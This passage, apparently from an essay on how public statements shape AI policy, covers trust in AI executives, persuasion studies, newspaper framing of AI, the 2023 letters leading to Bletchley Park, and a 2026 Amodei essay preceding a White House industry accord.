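Low public trust makes it harder for the heads of AI companies to persuade people. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them, and 74% had little or none. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, university researchers were the most trusted guides to AI safety, while a fifth of people trusted nobody. A 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss suggests how much trust matters. They gave Yale students articles on several topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic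 submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the topics, a net of about a fifth of readers moved toward the article's conclusion when they trusted the source, and under a tenth when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, and the students remembered the argument better than its source.

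Amodei might also get around the handicap by arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster and her colleagues found that a convicted criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, since he had nothing to gain from it. An executive who asks the government to restrain his own company benefits from the same effect, but only with listeners who believe he would lose something if it did. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was a shrewd reply because, if the public accepts it, Amodei's request will look self-serving.

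### Counting frames in the news

Researchers have also counted how often each way of describing AI appears in newspapers. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of *New York Times* coverage, ending in 2016. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but fear of losing control of AI had become more than three times as common as in the 1980s. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that reporters mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

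The choice of speakers may matter more than the balance of hope and fear. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles in six British news outlets for a 2018 report from the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. These findings support O'Sullivan's complaint that companies set the terms of the debate, though Musk was then best known in that debate for warning about AI.

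All three counts end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether race, abundance or extinction was the dominant framing in 2026. Counts also can't measure influence. Reporters may repeat a phrase because readers already think that way, and a phrase that appears once in a policymaker's briefing note may matter more than one repeated in many headlines.

### From two letters to Bletchley Park

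The 2023 letters are the most commonly cited example of public statements changing policy. On 29 March, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper on AI that favored innovation, proposed no new regulator, and mentioned existential risk only in passing. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. About a week later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, and on 1 November ministers from 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park. In their declaration, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test frontier models.

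The order of events fits the claim that the letters caused the summit. Stronger evidence is that Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech the week before the summit, as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had done in September. At the very least, the statement gave politicians a sentence to quote that famous people had signed. *Big bang, low bar* recalls how surprising it was that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing the subject. The editors of *Nature* were irritated enough to urge everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

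There are at least three other explanations. The first is that ChatGPT by itself would have forced governments to act. Ten days before the extinction statement, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had already agreed on a process for discussing AI. The second is that the statement's most powerful signatories may already have made its point to Sunak in person. He met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, and the account they issued afterward mentioned "existential threats". The three executives then signed the statement. The third is that Sunak wanted Britain to matter in technology after it left the European Union, and a summit on a subject no other country yet led was an easy way to achieve that.

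I think governments would probably have held a large meeting on AI in 2023 without the letters, but it would have been less about catastrophe. In Entman's terms, governments adopted the signatories' definition of the problem but not the pause letter's remedy, since none imposed a moratorium. More than 100 organizations and experts, including trade unions, complained to Sunak that the summit had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. Headline experiments don't measure this institutional kind of distraction.

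### From an essay to an accord in 17 days

Amodei published his essay calling for pacing on 12 September 2026. Seventeen days later, which is fast for Washington, he stood in the White House as Trump and six executives signed the accord on self-policing. The essay had put outside scrutiny of AI companies on front pages, Altman and Musk had endorsed it, and the accord included external auditors. These events suggest that the essay influenced the accord, but they don't prove it.

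Trump's behavior between the essay and the accord suggests that the essay did not persuade him. He called the danger a hoax two days after the essay appeared and again a week later. The essay's new proposals were a limit on how fast companies may advance and shared safety standards, and the accord includes neither.

The Hugging Face attack could have prompted both documents. It had alarmed Amodei, and the signatories' promise to keep their models from hacking other systems reads like a response to it. The administration had also favored voluntary arrangements since June, so someone unaware of the essay might have predicted another one that autumn.

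Fear of stricter rules may also explain the accord. Sanders and Casar had just unveiled their ban, California was speeding up its oversight law, and the midterms were five weeks away. Several polls had shown that voters were uneasy. A voluntary accord let the president appear to act and let the companies argue that legislation was unnecessary. Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, took up the idea only the week before the signing, which fits this explanation but also others.

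The essay may still have mattered by making it awkward to do nothing. People who disliked its author's remedy would then have needed one of their own, and the essay would have helped cause an agreement that he considered only a start. Drafts and messages from those 17 days could test this. The essay probably had less influence if officials were discussing a pact before 12 September, and more if Zuckerberg's first draft answered Amodei's proposals point by point.
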